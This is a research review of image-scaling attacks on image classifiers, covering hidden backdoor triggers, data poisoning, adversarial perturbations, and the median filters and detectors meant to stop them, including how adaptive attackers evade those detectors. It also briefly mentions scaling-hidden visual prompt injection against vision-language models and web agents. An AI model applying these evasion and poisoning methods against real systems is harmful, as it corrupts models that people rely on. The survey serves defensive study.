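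The method worked on services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. Xiao and colleagues then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other things, each 800 by 600 pixels. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every image. Microsoft's service, which returns several kinds of description, tagged more than 60% of the images as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

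### Why changing a few pixels is enough

For an attack to succeed, the shrunken image must match the target and the full-size image must still look like the source. An enlarged copy of the target would meet only the first requirement. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) explained in *Adversarial Preprocessing* why attackers can often meet both.

To compute an output pixel, a scaling algorithm places a small window, called a kernel, over the source and averages the pixels inside it, usually giving more weight to those near the centre. For a single row s, output pixel p is:

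d(p) = Σᵤ w(g(p) − u) · s(u)

Here g(p) is the position of the window's centre, and w gives a pixel's weight as a function of its distance from that point. The window moves β source pixels between consecutive output pixels, where β is the scaling ratio. If the kernel width σ is smaller than β, the window skips some source pixels, which then have no effect on the result.

Suppose a row of eight pixels, all with value 200, shrinks to two, so β is 4. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each group of four, say the third and the seventh. The attacker sets those two to 0:

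200, 200, **0**, 200, 200, 200, **0**, 200

| Method | Source pixels read for each output pixel | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bilinear with a kernel of width 2 | 2 | 100, 100 |
| Average of each group of four | 4 | 150, 150 |

With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker can make the output completely black by blackening two of the eight pixels. They would have to blacken four with bilinear scaling and all eight with averaging.

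In two dimensions the savings multiply. Quiring and colleagues give an upper limit for r, the share of source pixels that the algorithm uses:

r ≤ σₕσᵥ / (βₕβᵥ)

The subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. When β = 4 in both directions, nearest-neighbour scaling (σ = 1) reads 1/16 of the pixels. For the 896 by 896 photograph of a stop sign in the introduction, that is 50,176 out of 802,816. A bilinear kernel of width 2 reads at most a quarter of the pixels, and a bicubic kernel of width 4 may read all of them.

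An attacker who can submit larger files can make r smaller. At β = 10, nearest-neighbour scaling reads only 1% of the pixels. The limit can also make an algorithm look safer than it is, because it counts every pixel in the window equally. A bicubic kernel gives little weight to the pixels near its edge, so an attacker can concentrate changes on the few in the middle.

The underlying problem is known in signal processing as aliasing. It occurs when samples of a signal are too sparse to capture its fine detail, so they seem to describe a different signal. Avoiding it requires a sampling rate of at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. In a scaling attack, the attacker causes aliasing deliberately by adding fine detail at exactly the spacing at which the algorithm samples the image.

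### Differences between libraries

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries: OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0. The table shows the kernel widths they found.

| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | Not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

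Bilinear rescaling can be much more secure in one library than in another. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the kernel stays two pixels wide however much the image shrinks. In Pillow, it widens with the scaling ratio β, so at β = 4 it is eight pixels wide and neighbouring windows overlap. An attacker who changes an input pixel to control one output pixel then also disturbs the next one.

An attacker can sometimes make a fixed kernel even narrower by choosing the image's size. OpenCV centres its window for output pixel p at g(p) = (p + 0.5)β − 0.5, counting pixels from zero. If β is 4, the first centre is at 1.5, so the bilinear method averages the two pixels on either side. If β is 5, the centre falls on pixel 2, so the neighbouring pixels get a weight of zero and the method behaves like nearest-neighbour scaling. The same happens at every odd whole-number ratio, and with bicubic and Lanczos scaling.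 For a network with 224 by 224 inputs that uses bilinear scaling, submitting an image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels instead of 896 by 896 reduces the share of pixels that affect the result from 25% to 4%.

Xiao and colleagues' sheep image shrank from 672 to 224 pixels wide, a ratio of exactly 3. By this formula, the bilinear scaling in Caffe, which uses OpenCV, would have copied every third pixel in each row and ignored the rest. Quiring and colleagues did not exploit this effect in their tests, which used a range of ratios.

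### What current versions do by default

OpenCV's default resizing method, bilinear scaling, is still vulnerable. *OpenCV 5 Is Here* (Gola and Singh, 2026) announced a major new version in June 2026, but OpenCV's documentation, *Geometric Image Transformations*, still lists bilinear scaling as the default. It recommends area scaling for shrinking images because the result generally looks best, and doesn't mention security. According to a reply in the OpenCV forum discussion *Anti-aliased downscaling in opencv for ML preprocessing, is it possible?*, many programs rely on the old behaviour, so improvements tend to arrive as new options that programmers have to select. This is probably why the default has not changed.

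TensorFlow now has an anti-aliasing option that widens the kernel when an image shrinks, as Pillow does. But TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* lists bilinear scaling as the default method, with anti-aliasing off by default. So does keras3's *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*, which documents the R version of Keras.

One weakness in TensorFlow seems to have become smaller. Version 1.14 centred its window at g(p) = pβ, so bilinear scaling became nearest-neighbour scaling at any whole-number ratio, including 4. The current documentation has an example that shrinks five rows to three, and its first output row mixes the first two source rows two to one. OpenCV's formula gives exactly this mixture, whereas the old formula would have copied the first row unchanged. Bilinear scaling should therefore now become nearest-neighbour scaling only at odd whole-number ratios.

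According to PyTorch's *Resize*, bilinear and bicubic scaling in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, have always used anti-aliasing for images in Pillow's format. Since version 0.17, they also use it by default for tensors, the arrays of numbers that PyTorch itself works with. These tests did not cover attacks on the new anti-aliasing options in TensorFlow and PyTorch, but the options widen the kernel in the same way as Pillow and should make the attack harder for the same reason.

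According to Pillow's documentation, its bilinear and bicubic filters use every pixel that may contribute to the output. However, version 7.0.0 still always used nearest-neighbour scaling for images stored with a limited palette of colours or in pure black and white. A program that resizes such an image before converting it to full colour could be vulnerable whichever filter the programmer chose.

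### Averaging every pixel

An ideal algorithm would read every source pixel and give each the same weight. Area scaling does this by dividing the image into blocks and averaging each block. Averaging takes longer than copying single pixels and can blur details that a classifier needs.

Quiring and colleagues tested the attacks on VGG19, an image classifier with 224 by 224 inputs, using photographs from ImageNet. They paired 600 source images with randomly chosen targets from other classes, at scaling ratios between 2 and 10. An attack met the first requirement if VGG19's top five labels for the shrunken image included any of its top five for the target. To test the second, they showed attack images to 36 people and asked which of three classes they could see. The attack passed if a person chose only the source's class.

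The standard attack almost always produced the target's label, whichever library did the scaling. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. People missed most of the hidden images at ratios above 5 with OpenCV and TensorFlow, but they always noticed the hidden image with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attacker had to change so much of the source. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method, which has a kernel one pixel wide, gave no such protection.

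Quiring and colleagues then adapted the attack to Pillow. To keep the changes less visible, they let the optimiser change two pixels freely in each window and the others by at most 10 brightness levels. The attack reached the target in none of 120 attempts on bilinear scaling and one of 120 on bicubic scaling, and that one left obvious traces of the hidden picture.

The standard attack doesn't apply to area scaling, which works on blocks instead of rows and columns, so two new attacks were designed for it. The first spreads small changes over a whole block until its average reaches the target value. The second reaches the target by setting as few pixels as possible to 0 or 255. For example, if all sixteen pixels in a block have the value 200 and the target is 100, it turns eight of them black.

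Both attacks produced the target's label every time, and both ruined the source image. Quiring and colleagues measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are more alike:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference)

They regarded values above 25 decibels (a typical difference of about 14 brightness levels) as a strong match, and values below 15 (about 45 levels) as a failed attack. The first attack averaged 8.6 decibels (roughly 95 levels) and the second 6.7 (roughly 118). The second attack typically changed around half of all pixels, and 28% in the most favourable cases.

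In a harder test, the attacker could choose the source most similar to the target. Among the 100 best pairs, the average rose to 16 decibels for the first attack and 12 for the second. The first figure is slightly above the threshold for failure, so the conclusion that area scaling withstood this attack depends on Quiring and colleagues' own inspection of the images. They report that the target was visible in all of them. The user study did not include these images.

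Area scaling also leaves some of the manipulation in the shrunken image. In the row of eight pixels, the average was 150 instead of the original 200. The remaining traces were too weak to make the network output the attacker's label, but they sometimes made it output a different wrong label.

### Restoring the pixels

Quiring and colleagues developed two filters that repair an image before an ordinary algorithm shrinks it. The defender knows the algorithm and the output size, so they can identify which pixels the algorithm will read. The filters replace those pixels using the ones around them.

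The selective median filter works in three steps:

1. Find the set P of all pixels that the scaling algorithm will read.
2. Around each pixel in P, take a window twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling ratio, and leave out every pixel that belongs to P.
3. Replace the pixel with the median of the remaining values, which is the middle one when they are in order.

In the row of eight, the algorithm reads only the two black pixels. The other pixels in the window are all 200, so the filter restores both black pixels to their original value of 200. Nearest-neighbour scaling then returns 200, whereas area scaling returned 150.

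The median is hard to manipulate because a few extreme values barely affect it. At β = 4 in both directions, the window has 64 pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling reads about four of them, and an attacker would typically have to change about 30 of the other 60 to control the median.

The selective random filter replaces each pixel with a randomly chosen one from the same window. This takes less computing time, especially at high ratios, but adds noise to the image.

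Quiring and colleagues tested both filters on the attack images that had met both requirements against an unprotected algorithm. With either filter, none of these images received the target's label. The table shows how often the network's prediction matched its prediction for the original source image, for both attacked and ordinary images.

| Scaling algorithm | Median filter: attacked / ordinary | Random filter: attacked / ordinary |
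|---|---|---|
| OpenCV nearest neighbour | 99.6% / 99.0% | 89.3% / 89.1% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 100% / 99.4% | 97.7% / 98.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 100% / 99.2% | 91.4% / 93.4% |
| Pillow nearest neighbour | 100% / 99.6% | 88.1% / 90.4% |

The results for TensorFlow were nearly the same. The median filter restored between 99.6% and 100% of predictions across all the libraries. The random filter changed predictions on ordinary images almost as often as on attacked ones, so most of its errors evidently came from its own noise rather than from what remained of the attack.

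Both filters took much longer than nearest-neighbour scaling alone, but they were almost ten times faster than running VGG19 on the image. They would therefore add relatively little time for a defender who already uses a large network.

### Attacks on the filters

An attacker who knows about the median filter can try to make it keep the manipulated value. Suppose a window contains nine usable pixels with these values:

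90, 95, 100, 105, **110**, 115, 120, 125, 130

The median is 110. To make it 200, the attacker has to raise five of the nine pixels to 200, and choosing the five brightest requires the smallest changes. Quiring and colleagues proved that no other strategy needs fewer or smaller changes, provided the windows don't overlap. In practice the filter's windows do overlap, so one changed pixel can influence several medians, and the proof doesn't rule out a more efficient attack.

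In experiments by Quiring and colleagues, the attack on the median filter produced the target's label only when it could change about 40% of the pixels in each window. The attack on the random filter, which fills part of each window with the target value so that the filter is more likely to pick it, needed even more changes. Changing even 20% of the pixels left clear traces. When people were shown the attacks on the median filter, they noticed the manipulation in the vast majority of cases.

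These results are too narrow to support the claim in the paper's abstract that the defence stops "all possible attack variants". Every attack tested was meant to hide a complete picture of something else, rather than a small backdoor trigger or an adversarial perturbation, which would need to change the network's input much less.

The paper's own mathematics indicates why this matters. If the attacker has to change k pixels to move a window's median from m to p, the size of the change satisfies:

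‖change‖₂² ≤ k · (m − p)²

With k = 30, the L2 length of the change is at most 548 when m and p are 100 brightness levels apart, and at most 44 when they are 8 levels apart. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a general guarantee, because the size of the change depends on the source and target. They argue that it is very large when both show realistic content and m and p are far apart. An adversarial perturbation needs only a small gap, and other researchers later used such a perturbation to defeat the median filter.

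## Can rescaling hide backdoor triggers and poisoned training images?

A scaling attack that hides a complete picture has to replace the whole image the network sees, but a backdoor attacker needs to add only a small patch or a faint overlay to plant or activate the backdoor. Quiring and Rieck tested whether a scaling attack can hide these additions and whether the backdoor still works afterwards.

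### Hiding a trigger

The trigger was a filled black square in the lower-left corner of CIFAR-10 images, which were given false labels as in BadNets. The network takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the source images were 256 by 256. At this ratio of exactly 8, TensorFlow's bilinear scaling at the time copied single pixels, so only about one in 64 source pixels affected the result.

To hide the trigger at test time, the attacker uses an ordinary full-size photograph as the source and a 32 by 32 copy of it with the black square added as the target. The scaling attack produces a file that looks like the photograph but becomes the copy with the square when it is scaled down.

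An attacker who only supplies training data uses the same procedure on the poisoned training images. At test time, the attacker can hide the trigger again or show it openly. For example, the trigger could be a real object on a road sign, which would not require a scaling attack.

Hiding the trigger at test time didn't lower the attack success rate (ASR), which was almost 100% once 5% of the training images were poisoned. Hiding it in the training images as well gave the same result. When Quiring and colleagues repeated the test-time experiment in 2023, the ASR was 68% with 1% of the training images poisoned and 97% with 10%, and hiding the trigger changed these rates by less than one percentage point.

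The square left some unusual noise in the corner of the full-size image because black pixels contrast strongly with most backgrounds. Quiring and Rieck judged this hard to spot in a quick check. The scaling attack also hides the trigger but not the false label. A frog labelled "bird" still looks like a frog at full size, so an auditor who compares pictures with labels can catch the poisoned image without seeing the square.

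### Hiding a faint overlay

Their second attack keeps the correct labels. It follows a method that Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2018, which makes the network misclassify one particular image Z, say a photograph of a dog, as a cat. The attacker blends the dog faintly into many training pictures of cats:

X' = 0.3 · Z + 0.7 · X

An attacker can blend a photograph of a particular dog into training pictures of cats, so that the network learns to associate that dog with the label "cat". At test time the attacker submits the dog photograph unchanged. This is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor in the usual sense, because no trigger works on other images. A careful viewer can see a faint dog in the blended pictures, but a scaling attack hides it until the full-size files are shrunk.

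Across 50 random pairs of classes, the scaling attack reduced the success rate only slightly. It also hid the overlay better than it hid the black square. The overlay is weak and covers the whole image, so it becomes fine noise that Quiring and Rieck could not see even on close inspection.

### Why the first detectors missed the square

Xiao and colleagues suggested two ways of detecting scaling attacks. Both shrink the suspect image, enlarge it back to its original size and compare the result with the original. If the image contains a hidden picture, the two versions should differ.

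The histogram method converts both versions to grey and counts how many pixels have each of the 256 brightness levels. Colour scattering instead records, for each brightness level, how far its pixels lie from the centre of the image on average. Either way, each version becomes a list of 256 numbers, and the detector computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = (v · v') / (‖v‖ ‖v'‖)

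A value near 1 means that the lists are almost proportional, and a small trigger barely changes that value. For example, a 15 by 15 pixel black square in a 224 by 224 image covers 225 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.45%, and the rest still match. Neither method could reliably detect the hidden squares.

The overlay changes every part of the picture, so it is easier to detect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, the histogram method caught 94.5% of the poisoned images and colour scattering caught 48.2%.

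Quiring and Rieck then adapted the attack to the histogram method. They enlarged the target, adjusted its brightness levels to match the source's histogram, removed some noise and shrank it again. They then hid the adjusted target with an ordinary scaling attack. The attacker can prepare many such images and keep those the detector is least likely to flag. Detection fell considerably for both methods, while the poisoning worked almost as well as before.

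### Full-size files and shrunken images

These results concern checks on the full-size file, not defences that work on the network or on the shrunken images it receives. Quiring and Rieck set the scaling attack to reproduce the target to within one brightness level, so after shrinking, the poisoned data are almost identical to ordinary BadNets data. Spectral Signatures, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) should therefore perform about the same as they do against a visible patch.

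The way the attack works suggests that backdoor defences could still detect the trigger after downscaling, but this is an inference. Quiring and Rieck note that such defences would have to run after downscaling, but they tested only detectors of scaling attacks. *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification* (Reif, 2024) offers some indirect evidence. It used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer, and found that the poisoned network focused on the trigger when it was present in the downscaled image and otherwise used the features of the traffic sign. A defence that looks for this kind of shortcut could therefore detect it.

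The wrapper could still weaken these defences by misleading the people who use them. If an outlier filter flags a poisoned image and someone opens the full-size file to check, they will see nothing wrong and may put it back. A defender who picks the trusted images for NAD by looking at full-size files could also include images with hidden triggers. The simplest precaution is to save the shrunken images and inspect those.

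Checking shrunken images matters even more when the attacker hides a whole picture together with the trigger. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) attacked face recognition by stamping a blue square on photographs of 59 people and hiding each photograph inside one of a 60th person, the target. Every picture matches its label at full size, but after shrinking, the network receives other people's faces with a blue square and the target's name, as in an ordinary dirty-label attack.

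Their attack also removes a practical limit on scaling attacks, which normally work for only one input size. It hides a separate picture for each of several sizes by minimising the visible change and all the errors together:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖scaleⱼ(S + Δ) − Tⱼ‖₂

S is the source image, Δ is the change, and Tⱼ is the picture that should appear at size j. The same poisoned files gave an ASR of 100% whether the user trained the network on images 96, 112 or 224 pixels wide. At 224 pixels, poisoning 30 of the 4,921 images (0.61%) was enough for an ASR of 95.4%.

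Hiding a picture for each additional size makes the change to the image more visible. For faces hidden in 448 by 448 images, the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27.5 decibels with one hidden picture to 19.4 with three, well below the 25 decibels counted as a strong match in earlier work on preventing scaling attacks. In 1,024 by 1,024 images, the ratio was still 26.4 decibels with three hidden pictures. The attack failed whenever the user's resizing algorithm differed from the one the attacker assumed.

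Wang and colleagues acknowledge that backdoor defences could be used against their attack, but they tested none and consider them expensive or too demanding for many users. They suggest first resizing each image to a random intermediate size that is not a whole multiple of the final size. In their trials, the final image then always showed the source image instead of the hidden one.

### Newer detectors

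*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combined three detectors by majority vote. The first shrinks and enlarges the image, as before, but compares the result with the original pixel by pixel or by local structure. The second replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby, which tends to bring out a hidden picture. The third counts bright points in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly the image contains patterns of each spacing.

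The thresholds were set on one collection of photographs and tested on another. The combination classified 99.9% of images correctly when calibrated on examples of the attack, and 99.8% when calibrated only on clean images. However, every attack replaced the whole picture, so these figures don't apply to small triggers.

In 2023, Quiring and colleagues found that the third detector was right 50% of the time on equal numbers of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary photographs can also have several bright points, for example when they show a radiator grille.

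Quiring and colleagues improved on earlier uses of the spectrum by calculating where the peaks should be. A scaling attack changes pixels on a regular grid, which produces peaks at known positions. When an 896 by 896 pixel image shrinks to 224 by 224, the attacker changes roughly every fourth pixel, so peaks appear at multiples of 224 steps from the centre of the spectrum. Their new peak spectrum method measures how strong the spectrum is around these positions, and their new peak distance method measures how far the strongest nearby peaks are from them.

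The median filter that prevents scaling attacks can also be used to detect them. The detector repairs the pixels that the resizing algorithm will read, then compares the image before and after the repair. For small triggers, a "targeted patch" version checks one region at a time and compares only the repaired pixels.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over several libraries and algorithms, with thresholds set for about 1% false alarms. The last column gives the share of hidden squares that each method caught, calculated from its accuracy and false alarms.

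| Method | Whole picture replaced | 30% overlay | 15 by 15 black square | Squares caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum | 99.9 | 99.7 | 89.8 | about 81 |
| Peak distance | 100 | 99.7 | 81.0 | about 63 |
| Median filter, whole image | 99.8 | 93.5 | 50.2 | about 1 |
| Median filter, targeted patches | 96.5 | 60 or less | 76.4 | about 54 |
| Histogram | 98.9 | 92.5 | 50.4 | about 2 |

Half of the test images were clean, so a detector that never flagged an image would be 50% accurate. Accuracy therefore makes the results for small triggers look better than they are. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to catching only about half of the attacks, although Quiring and colleagues describe the patch methods as detecting at least three out of four.

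Peak spectrum's accuracy also depended on the trigger. It was 93.0% for a larger black circle but only 78.8% for a rainbow-coloured square, whose mixed colours produce weaker peaks. Calibrating the detector on one trigger and testing it on another made almost no difference, which is useful because a defender won't know the trigger in advance.

Even the best of these methods may leave enough poisoned images to plant a backdoor. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training images contain a hidden square. Peak spectrum would flag about 810 of them, wrongly flag about 1,060 clean images, and miss about 190 poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues needed only 115 poisoned images among about 600,000 for their blended trigger. But a defender who finds hundreds of manipulated images from one supplier can reject everything from that supplier.

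### When the attacker knows the detector

The frequency methods are the most accurate, but an attacker can evade them. To evade the peak spectrum detector, Quiring and colleagues weakened the spectrum at the positions it examines. Reducing it to a fifth of its strength cut the share of hidden squares detected from about 81% to about 23%. The backdoor's success rate stayed at about 77%, and the full-size image still closely resembled the original, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 34 decibels. Removing these frequencies entirely let every attack evade detection, although a defender could then flag images with unusually empty spectra.

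Adding false peaks elsewhere in the spectrum made the peak-distance detector miss all the hidden squares, but the images lost some brightness and contrast. Plain JPEG compression, which requires no knowledge of the detector, also made the squares harder to find and had little effect on the backdoor.

An attacker who replaces the whole picture has to sacrifice more to evade detection. Weakening the spectrum to a fifth of its strength still left about 45% of these attacks detectable, lowered their success rate from 100% to 84% and visibly damaged the image.

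Quiring and colleagues argue that the pixel-based methods should withstand an adaptive attacker. Enlarging an image uses every pixel, so hidden content that appears after shrinking will still be there after enlarging. Misleading the median filter requires visible changes to many surrounding pixels. These arguments are good for whole pictures, but Quiring and colleagues didn't run adaptive attacks on these detectors, and they concede that an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches. For small triggers, one method catches most of them until the attacker adapts, while another catches about half and may be harder to evade. Quiring and colleagues recommend using both.

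Detectors of hidden text face a similar problem. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tests a detector that rejects an image if text appears in its shrunken copies but not at full size. The attack images are meant to mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The detector rejected 40% of the attack images and none of the clean ones, but it rejected only 27.5% of the attack images after the image generator was retrained to evade it.

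### Traffic signs and stickers

In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues at Radboud University and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried several hidden attacks on images of German traffic signs. They enlarged the images to 800 by 800 pixels, then shrank them to 64 by 64 with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method, which reads only 0.64% of the pixels. Without poisoning, the network had a clean accuracy of 97.14%.

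| Hidden content | Labels | Training images altered | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow patch | Changed to "100 km/h" | 5% of all images | 99.03% | 97.08% |
| Green rectangle | Correct | 30% of the target class, about 1% of all images | 93.46% | 95.66% |
| A different sign | Correct at full size | All images of two classes | 98.41% and 99.58% | 84.94% |

The last attack alters training images of two signs so that each becomes a picture of the other when scaled down. The network learns the wrong label for both signs, so the attack needs no trigger. But the network also mislabels both signs in clean test images, so anyone who checks accuracy for each class will notice.

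The green rectangle is the more worrying attack because it can't be detected from the labels or the clean accuracy. It worked much better than Turner and colleagues' patches, which mostly failed on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. It isn't clear why, since the datasets and triggers differ. With only 5% of the target class altered, the attack success rate was 22.85%.

Reif and colleagues then put real stickers on traffic signs. A yellow sticker made the network trained on yellow patches report a 100 km/h limit, while pink and green stickers had no effect. The yellow training patches had varied in shape, shade, size and position, which probably helped the network recognise a real sticker. The green trigger had never varied, and a sticker worked only if its shade and position were close to the original. Reif and colleagues call the yellow sticker reliable under different lighting, angles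 and distances, but they give no success rate.

Reif and colleagues tried only one defence, frequency analysis. The spectrum of an attacked image showed irregularities that the original lacked, but so did the spectrum of an ordinary image that had been shrunk. This could cause many false alarms on pictures collected from the internet, which people have often resized. They compared example spectra and did not measure a detection rate, so their result doesn't show how often the more precise peak methods would produce such false alarms.

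According to Reif's longer report, removing the trigger may not be enough when the training data is mislabelled. After a filter removes the hidden yellow patch, a picture of some other sign is still labelled "100 km/h", which can harm training. If the label is correct, removing the trigger leaves a normal training image.

Reif and colleagues call the scaling attack "universally compatible" with other backdoor and evasion attacks. Their evidence for backdoors is good. With 10% of the training data poisoned, a hidden WaNet warp had an attack success rate of 96.09% and a hidden blended image 99.81%, so the scaling attack can hide subtle changes as well as patches. These tests all used nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 12.5, which is close to ideal for the attacker. They did not test evasion attacks such as adversarial examples, and argue only that the scaling attack should work the same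 way for any hidden content.

### Do people notice?

Attackers hide poisoned training images to get them past human inspection. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly and Flanery (2024) tested how well people detect a scaling attack. They asked participants about a neural network that performed poorly, without first telling them that such an attack had altered its dataset. Participants detected the attack so rarely that Kelly and Flanery consider it viable in a workplace or academic setting.

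Even after Kelly and Flanery revealed the attack, participants couldn't reliably tell attacked images from clean ones.

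## Do scaling defences hold when the hidden content is an adversarial perturbation?

A scaling attacker who hides one picture inside another has to control the resized image completely, and the median filter makes this impossible without visible damage. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's input only slightly, so hiding one takes much less control. A filter that stops hidden pictures might therefore still let perturbations through.

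Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested this by attacking the resizing step and the classifier together. (A different Gao and colleagues studied adversarial training against backdoors.) Their attacker sends images to a finished system and sees only the label it returns, not the probabilities or parameters. The attacker must first work out the resizing algorithm and any filter in front of it, which takes a few hundred queries once per system.

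### Searching at the network's resolution

An attacker who sees only labels has to search along the boundary between classes. HopSkipJump, one of the two existing attacks that Gao and colleagues built on, works roughly like this:

1. Take an image that the system misclassifies and move it towards the original photograph until the label is about to change back.
2. Add many small random patterns to the image at that point and note which ones keep the wrong label.
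3. Use the answers to estimate which direction leads most directly into the wrong class.
4. Take a step in that direction and start again.

Resizing makes the attack's random patterns inefficient. For example, when OpenCV's bilinear scaling shrinks a 672 by 672 pixel image to a network's 224 by 224 input, a ratio of exactly 3, it copies one pixel in nine and ignores the rest. Eight-ninths of every random pattern therefore has no effect on the label but still makes the perturbation larger than it needs to be.

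Scaling-aware noise sampling instead draws the random pattern u at 224 by 224, then projects it back to a full-size pattern U that affects the resized image in roughly the same way. An exact projection would require solving a complete scaling attack for every pattern, so Gao and colleagues use a single gradient:

U = ∇_V ‖ scale(h(X + V)) − ( scale(h(X)) + u ) ‖₂², at V = 0

Here X is the current image, V is a full-size change to it, and h is the filter, if there is one. Without a filter, the gradient is zero for every pixel that the resizing ignores, so the pattern changes only pixels that the resizing uses. In a test on 50 face photographs, using the gradient instead of the exact projection lowered the success rate only slightly, from 63.7% to 60.0%.

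A simpler method is to attack the network at 224 by 224 and then hide the finished adversarial example with an ordinary scaling attack. This two-step attack did much worse than the joint attack. Even without a filter, it did worse with 20,000 queries than the joint attack did with 5,000.

Gao and colleagues explain that an attack of this kind looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the resulting image lies just across the class boundary. The scaling attack reproduces that image only approximately, and a small error can put it back in the correct class. With the median filter, the two-step attack did worse when the attacker had used more queries on the example, probably because the example was then even closer to the boundary. The joint attack avoids this problem by testing every candidate on the whole system.

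For a scaling attack to work, the hidden content has to survive small errors in the resized image. This qualifies the argument by Reif and colleagues that such an attack should work the same way for any hidden content.

### How much the attacker gains

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. A uniform change to a 672 by 672 image has three times the L2 length of the same change to a 224 by 224 image, because the larger image has nine times as many pixels. To compare the two, Gao and colleagues divided the length by the scaling ratio and called the result the scaled L2 norm. The table shows how often HopSkipJump succeeded with a scaled L2 norm of at most 1.0.

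| What the attacker faced | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Unprotected resizing, ordinary random patterns | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Unprotected resizing, scaling-aware patterns | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Median filter, scaling-aware patterns | 39.2% | 67.0% |

The improvement came from choosing random patterns that suited the resizing step. Attacking the whole system without such patterns gained the attacker little. Sign-OPT, the other attack, gave similar results at 10,000 queries, with success rates of 30.5% against the classifier alone, 66.3% through unprotected resizing and 34.4% through the median filter.

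The attacker's gain closely follows the scaling ratio, so an attacker who can submit larger files gains more. On face photographs, the median perturbation after 10,000 queries had a scaled length of 5.26 for the classifier alone, 1.73 at a ratio of 3 and 1.03 at a ratio of 5. These are reductions by factors of about 3 and 5, as expected if the attacker puts the same perturbation on only the pixels that the resizing copies. Both ratios are odd whole numbers, at which OpenCV's bilinear scaling is most vulnerable, so other ratios may help the attacker less.

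The attacker can change the full-size file less, although the network still receives a perturbation of the usual size. This also makes adversarial training less useful in practice, because its perturbation budget applies to the network's input. In one example with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an attacker who knew its parameters, the perturbation had a scaled length of 17.44 without resizing and 5.84 with it. The attacker could therefore fool the network with about a third of the change to the file, even though the network was no less robust at its own resolution.

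The attack also worked on a commercial image-recognition service from Tencent. Gao and colleagues tried it on 100 photographs, and the 3,000 queries for each photograph cost $1.18. They counted an attack as successful if the service's score for the original label fell from above 50% to below 10%. Within a scaled budget of 2.0, the joint attack succeeded on 51.7% of the photographs and the ordinary attack on 21.8%.

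### Why the median filter helps less against small changes

The median of a group of pixels is hard to move far but easy to move slightly. Consider again a window with nine usable pixels:

90, 95, 100, 105, **110**, 115, 120, 125, 130

The number of pixels an attacker must change to shift the median depends on how many have values between the current median and the desired one. For a small perturbation, there may be hardly any. For example, raising the median from 110 to 113 means changing only the middle pixel, by 3 levels, while raising it to 200 takes large changes to five pixels.

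Averaging protects better against such small shifts than taking the median. To raise the average of these nine pixels by 3, the attacker needs a change with an L2 length of at least 9, compared with 3 for the median. Even if all nine pixels had the same value, which is the worst case for the attacker, raising the median by 3 would take a length of only about 6.7. The median is a good defence against hidden pictures because it ignores extreme values, but this doesn't help when the attacker doesn't need extreme values.

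The filter does hinder an attacker who doesn't account for it. Once the median pixel rises above the next-highest value, raising it further doesn't change the median, so a search along a fixed direction adds useless changes. Gao and colleagues used the true median in the forward pass but replaced it in the gradient with a weighted average of the values between the 20th and 80th percentiles. Without this adjustment, the attack's success rate at 10,000 queries was 19.0%, compared with 33.0% against the classifier alone.

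Gao and colleagues say they circumvented four of five defences, including the median filter. By this they mean that the attacker still did better than against the classifier alone. But the filter removed most of the advantage that unprotected resizing gave the attacker, cutting the success rate at 10,000 queries from 74.0% to 39.2%.

### Why detectors see little

The other three defences they circumvented were the detectors in Decamouflage. A hidden picture is fairly easy to detect because the shrunken image shows something else entirely, whereas a hidden perturbation leaves the shrunken image looking almost the same. For the shrink-and-enlarge detector, the scores of attacked and ordinary images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

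The spectrum detector's result is less informative, because Quiring and colleagues found it no better than guessing even on ordinary scaling attacks. They did not test their own peak detectors on adversarial perturbations.

Those detectors may also have difficulty detecting adversarial perturbations. A hidden picture has large light and dark areas, which produce strong peaks when the attacker repeats them on a regular grid of pixels. A perturbation is often faint noise without such areas, so its peaks should be weaker. Gao and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on examples might still find the noise, although an attacker who knew the detector could include it in the search for a perturbation.

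### Why the random filter held

The random filter replaces the vulnerable pixels with randomly chosen neighbours. When it was used, Gao and colleagues could not use the resizing step to improve their attack, even when the attacker knew the network's parameters.

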